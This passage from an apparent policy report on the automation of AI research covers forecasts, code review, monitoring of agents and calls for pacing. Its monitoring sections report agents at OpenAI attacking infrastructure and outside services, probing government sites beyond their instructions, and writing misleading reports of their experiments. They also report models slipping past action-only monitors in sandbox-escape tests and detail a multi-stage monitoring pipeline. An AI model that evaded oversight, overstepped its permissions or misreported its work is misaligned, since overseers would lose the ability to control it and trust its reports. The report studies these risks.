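Suppose agents can find 60% of the possible improvements, at a tenth of what it would cost people to find them. A company should begin by spending only on agents. Once they have found about 93% of the improvements they can reach, 44% of all improvements remain, and people can find the next one for less. Doubling the spending on agents would reduce the 44% only to 40%. The company should therefore go back to paying people until a better agent comes out.

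In this model, each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, after which people continue at their old pace. The jumps might be hard to see in practice, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives agents something new to refine.

Tests of research agents fit this description quite well. Prime Intellect's agents got stuck when every idea had to be new, and on TasteVal the models' efficiency has improved much faster than the quality of their final results.

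Agents are becoming more capable, however. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could find improvements to leading algorithms equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work. By August, Claude Fable 5 could redo most of the speedrun community's work on the optimizer, although it would probably make less progress on a problem that people had not already worked on.

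In the apple-picking model, AI progress can also accelerate in a self-sustaining way. When agents work on AI, the improvements they find extend the reach of the next generation. If each doubling of an agent's time horizon lets it find enough improvements to more than double the next model's horizon, agents can keep improving AI without people. This depends on whether there are many improvements just beyond the reach of today's agents or a wide gap with few. Nobody knows how many there are, because a count would have to include ideas nobody has had yet.

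Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out the help that agents give people, which is probably most of agents' current effect, so it makes them look less useful than they are. It also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes agents look more useful than they are. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why agents get stuck than for forecasting.

### Forecasts of full automation

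In September 2026, OpenAI repeated its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It gave no probability of success, but says it met its earlier target for a research intern on time. In May, Jack Clark had estimated a 60% chance that a system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, which was his personal judgement. That is a more demanding standard than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's researcher would work under human supervision.

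A much more cautious forecast rests on an explicit model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a growth model by Kwa with eight parameters. If AI can do a share f of research tasks, people spend all their time on the rest, and labour is effectively

L / (1 − f)

so automating half of the tasks doubles labour and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. As effective compute grows, f approaches 1 but never reaches it. Kwa also assumes that growth in staff and compute slows down after 2029. Even so, most of the model's runs pass 99% by the early to mid-2030s. To push the date beyond 2036, improvements would have to get harder to find quickly *and* greater capabilities would have to bring little extra automation.

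Kwa started from an uplift of 1.3 to 2 in January 2026. With the middle values of his ranges, the uplift would reach only about 2.5 by January 2027. Cotra's rough estimate for November 2026 is 10, so either Kwa's forecast is already out of date or Cotra's estimate is much too high.

Cotra extrapolates that if faster research produces models that speed up research even more, superintelligence could arrive within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive because it assumes that a trend measured over a few months will continue through every bottleneck.

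In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use more methods and reach a similar conclusion. They work at the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They get a date in the second half of 2027 by extending the recent trend in research taste, late 2027 by extending the automation levels that Anthropic reported, and mid-2028 by extending staff's reports of their own uplift from AI.

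The agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence. They rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment the biggest influence on their forecast. If METR's estimate were 1.3 instead of 2, most of the dates would move together.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the forecasters had become less optimistic about early speed-ups. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's assessment implied for November. Lifland and colleagues admit this. Changing a forecast after a surprise is reasonable, but a model that was so far off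 over three months may also be wrong about the next twelve. Kwa had already criticised the model in February because one parameter, which describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, largely because of AI's sudden success in mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published two weeks later, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance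 above 50%.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR (Kwa) | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated around 2032 |
| Clark | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that can build its own successor |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated researcher under human supervision by March 2028 (a goal) |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
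| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation around 2040 (median) |

Some of the forecasts are compatible because they concern different events. OpenAI could have a good automated researcher in 2028 and still need people for the last 1% of the work in 2032. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree less than their headline dates suggest, and they agreed that even a 20% chance calls for serious preparation. The November forecasts are earlier mainly because of METR's assessment of a single company, and most of the key evidence for that assessment is secret. The assessment is a good reason to forecast an earlier date, but it is weak evidence for any particular year.

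### Why experts still disagree

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the idea that little needs to change. They accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect the speed at which people and organisations change to determine how quickly AI affects the world.

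This is a good objection to Patel's argument, which generalises from mathematics to everything else. Agents have proved famous theorems, but they have also written research papers that experts rejected outright. The objection is less effective against the growth model, because a loop in AI research could run on checkable tasks alone. An agent can lower a model's pretraining loss without anyone having to reorganise a hospital. But the objection applies again at the next step, since a model with a lower loss still has to become useful to people who work in hospitals.

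Participants in a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already disagreed about whether a feedback loop was beginning. The two sides can agree on how much code agents write and still choose different values for a and σ in the growth model. Someone who thinks research is mostly carrying out known ideas, and that small experiments are enough, will choose a large a and a high σ. Someone who thinks it depends on rare insights and very large experiments will choose low values and expect each acceleration to run out.

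Better data could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their methods improve, how they divide spending among staff, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could measure σ directly by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute, but it would have to hold back compute from some of its own researchers.

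## Who checks the work of research agents, and who decides how fast to go?

Faster AI research can lead to still faster research only if the improvements are real. Someone has to check that a code change works, that an experiment supports its conclusion and that the agents did no damage in the process. Agents now produce work in a fraction of the time it used to take, but people can't read it any faster than before, and they still do much of the checking.

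### When writing takes no time

By Amdahl's law, the time people spend reviewing limits how much a team can finish. Suppose a code change used to take five hours to write and an hour to review. If agents do all the writing, the team can finish at most six times as many changes, and only if everyone reviews all day. To go faster, the team has to review less carefully or hand some of the reviewing to AI.

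Code is also harder to review when nobody on the team wrote it. People who write a program by hand usually remember why they wrote it that way, while a reviewer has to work out the reasons. One employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Fixes that pass the tests

Automatic tests are the obvious way to save reviewers' time. METR (2026) measured how much such tests miss on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests agents' fixes for 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code.

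The maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistent reviewing. To measure the inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

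Some of the rejected fixes worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others passed the tests even though they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, so the tests in this benchmark are more often too lenient than too strict.

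The share of rejected fixes is probably lower for the models of late 2026, because the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The agents also had only one attempt, while people usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems. But the fixes were small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average, and tests and reviewers can miss more in a longer change.

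### AI reviewers

At Anthropic, Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai and found that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. This is a useful gain, because some very good engineers had missed these bugs.

It is not enough to keep up with the amount of new code, however. Suppose that a company writes eight times as much code with as many serious bugs per line as before, and that its AI reviewer catches a third of the bugs that people miss. The number of bugs that reach users would then be

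8 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 5.3

times as high as before. The real figure could be much lower if Claude's code contains fewer serious bugs than people's, or higher if people now read each line less carefully. Anthropic hasn't said how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which also take up people's time.

Anthropic attributes the bugs in this test to mistakes by its engineers. When Claude both writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same problems in both roles, in which case the one-third figure overstates how much its review adds. Research conclusions are even harder to check than code, because few come with a test that would fail if they were wrong, and agents have written misleading reports of their own experiments.

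### Monitoring agents while they work

Reviewing finished work cannot prevent damage an agent does while producing it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI compromised the company's research infrastructure and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI was already monitoring the work it considered most risky, then extended the monitoring to much more of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If a serious violation seems likely, the system alerts staff, whom OpenAI expects to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes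 that the alarm is false.

The stages are necessary because harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 9 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. People could not investigate that many alarms a day for long without becoming careless. If a second stage dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, staff receive about 18 alarms, of which 8 are real, but two harmful actions go unnoticed instead of one. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

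Such a system depends on what its monitors can see. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its output and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

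AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. These tests show only what models can do when instructed, but the July incident makes it hard to assume that agents never use such abilities unprompted. The institute also says no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

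### Faults that pass from one model to the next

A fault in a model that helps train its successor can spread to later models, whereas an ordinary bug stays in one program. For example, if a model that grades answers in training gives slightly higher grades to those that sound confident, the next model learns to sound more confident than it should. That model may then grade answers for its own successor with a stronger bias toward confidence, and may also write tests that miss the fault.

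A simple model shows when this becomes a problem. Let d be how often a model shows some unwanted behaviour, r the factor by which the behaviour would grow in the next model if nobody intervened, and c the share of it that developers find and remove. In the next generation, the behaviour then occurs at a rate of

r × (1 − c) × d

If r is 1.5, developers must remove at least a third of the behaviour in each generation to stop it from growing. If they remove only a fifth, the behaviour becomes 1.2 times as common with each new model and about six times as common after ten. Nobody seems to have measured r. It may well be below 1 for most faults, since a new model also learns from a lot of material that the old one didn't help produce. The danger is greatest for faults that are hard to detect, because c is then close to zero.

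Anthropic thinks rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound until people lose control of them. It also thinks well-behaved models could find safety methods that people have missed, and says this is one of the things it is least certain about.

Faster progress makes the problem worse, because people have less time to examine each model before it starts work on the next one. AISI warns that progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, about the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

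### What OpenAI's pause did

OpenAI's response to the July incident is a rare example of a leading company slowing its own research. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service in which models in training run code, and it later restored the service with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

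On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted Astra, a class of models it had not yet released. OpenAI said that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but that early tests could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. From then on, Astra could run only in more secure environments. According to OpenAI, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra fell by another 59.2% in the following week, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

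These percentages are enough to work out how much the limits reduced the total. If A is the number of GPUs that Astra had before the limits and B the number that other models had,

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B is about 2.9 times A. Astra therefore had roughly a quarter of the GPUs. It lost more than half of them, but the total fell by only about 2%.

The limits kept a possibly dangerous model out of environments that were not secure enough, as OpenAI had intended. They were much less effective at slowing research down. Researchers often test ideas on one model and later apply them to a stronger one, so some of the work on other models could still speed up Astra's development. The figures cover only a week and one kind of training, and a longer restriction might have a larger effect once researchers ran out of useful work to do on other models. OpenAI concludes that discussions about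 the pace of AI should also cover what happens to the compute that new rules free up.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. In September, the company paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

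In August, the Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) quoted online commenters who saw OpenAI's first pause as fashionable marketing, or suspected that safety might become a standard excuse for disappointing training runs. They also pointed out that outsiders could not check whether the new safeguards worked. 刘 notes that investors were unhappy with OpenAI's revenue growth at the time. That could be a reason to invent an excuse, but it is also a reason not to delay a product. The marketing theory is hard to believe, because the pause followed a real attack on another company and OpenAI's account of it was embarrassing. The complaint about verification is stronger, since nearly everything known about the pause comes from OpenAI.

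### Slowing down alone or together

So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves when to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate pause.

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the letter rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would bring serious risks, and having the option to set the pace is a good response. The letter doesn't argue for any of them in detail. IFP found empirical support for the first, though with a lot of uncertainty. It found the other two hard to measure but serious enough to justify preparation. The newsletter Turing Post similarly argues that people who put the chance of human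 extinction above 10% should explain how they reached the number and what would change it.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would mainly change who is in the lead. The argument is reasonable, but the condition also makes the offer easy to make, because nobody can yet meet it. Several companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

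Anthropic compares the problem to arms control and notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. OpenAI's August figures suggest that an inspector who counted only the GPUs in use would have seen almost no change after the limits on Astra, so an agreement would also need a way to tell what the chips are doing. IFP therefore wants the US government and industry to develop verification technology now, including a data centre built so that outsiders can check how it is used. It thinks the government could enforce rules on American companies without such technology, but that doing so might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies.

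The US government has shown little interest in slowing down. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, but that President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

Another hope is that safety research will speed up too, which would make a slowdown less necessary. One of OpenAI's stated reasons for building an automated AI researcher is that it could also work on safety. The company admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and can't assume that safety will keep pace. Fortune reports that many safety experts fear safety research will fall behind.

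Their fear is well founded for at least part of the field. Agents improve fastest at work that can be scored easily and reliably, such as reducing pretraining loss. There is no comparable measure of whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. The hope is more realistic for computer security, where an agent can try to break into a system and see whether it succeeds. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Better security would limit the damage a badly behaved model could do, but would not make the model behave well.

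### What "pacing" could mean

The word "pacing" in the employees' letter could cover almost any policy. IFP suggests that governments and companies first decide which kinds of automated research would be dangerous, and at what level. A company that passed such a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute to other work, such as safety research, defences against misuse or bringing existing AI to more users. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

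This proposal takes account of what happened at OpenAI, where compute moved to other models. Without guidance, much of the compute would probably go to the next most useful kind of AI research, which might carry similar risks. The hard part is the threshold. Anthropic's policy already contains one, a doubling of progress because of AI, but METR's assessment shows how difficult it is to tell whether a company has reached it. IFP doesn't think current evidence justifies carrying out such a plan, but it wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to prepare guidelines in advance, because a rushed response could be much cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

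### What companies should measure and disclose

Governments and outside researchers could judge these questions better if they knew more about what happens inside the companies. IFP lists five kinds of information that companies should publish.

| Information | Examples |
|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | Results of internal models on long and messy tasks; how much each stage of training contributes to progress |
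| Skills needed for AI research | Tests of debugging, choosing between hypotheses and coordinating a project |
| Automation inside the company | How often people review each type of task; compute for experiments designed by AI and by people; the gap between internal and released models |
| Risk management | Safety rules, how the company applies them, and incidents |
| Intended behaviour | The document that sets out the values and rules a model should follow |

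Data on how often people review agents' work would be especially useful. Anthropic has published the share of its code that Claude writes, but this doesn't show how much of the code a person has read. If people reviewed a smaller share of the work while the number of incidents rose, outsiders would have an early sign that checking was not keeping up.

AISI also wants governments and the public to have the evidence they need to track automation. It cares about both how fast models improve and how much of the next model's development AI carries out, since that share determines how far one generation can shape the next. The institute's tests of monitorability measure whether people could still notice if the agents did something wrong, which a company's productivity figures don't cover.

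US law requires little of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use internally, but neither law has requirements specific to automated research. IFP says neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. A federal bill introduced the same month, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved.

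IFP favours laws that require companies to disclose information about risk management, incidents and intended behaviour, and that protect whistleblowers. It would leave the other disclosures voluntary. OpenAI goes further and says companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

IFP believes that worries about trade secrets are manageable, because the leading companies probably all know most of the technical facts already. That may be true of general scaling laws, but it is less convincing for the figures that matter most here, which are how fast each company's models are improving and how much each cause contributes. IFP asks companies to publish these figures, but Anthropic considered some of them sensitive enough to redact from METR's assessment.

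IFP suggests that companies disclose the most sensitive details only to the US government, which would then need people who could interpret them. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies, where they could follow major research projects and see how each company manages the risks.
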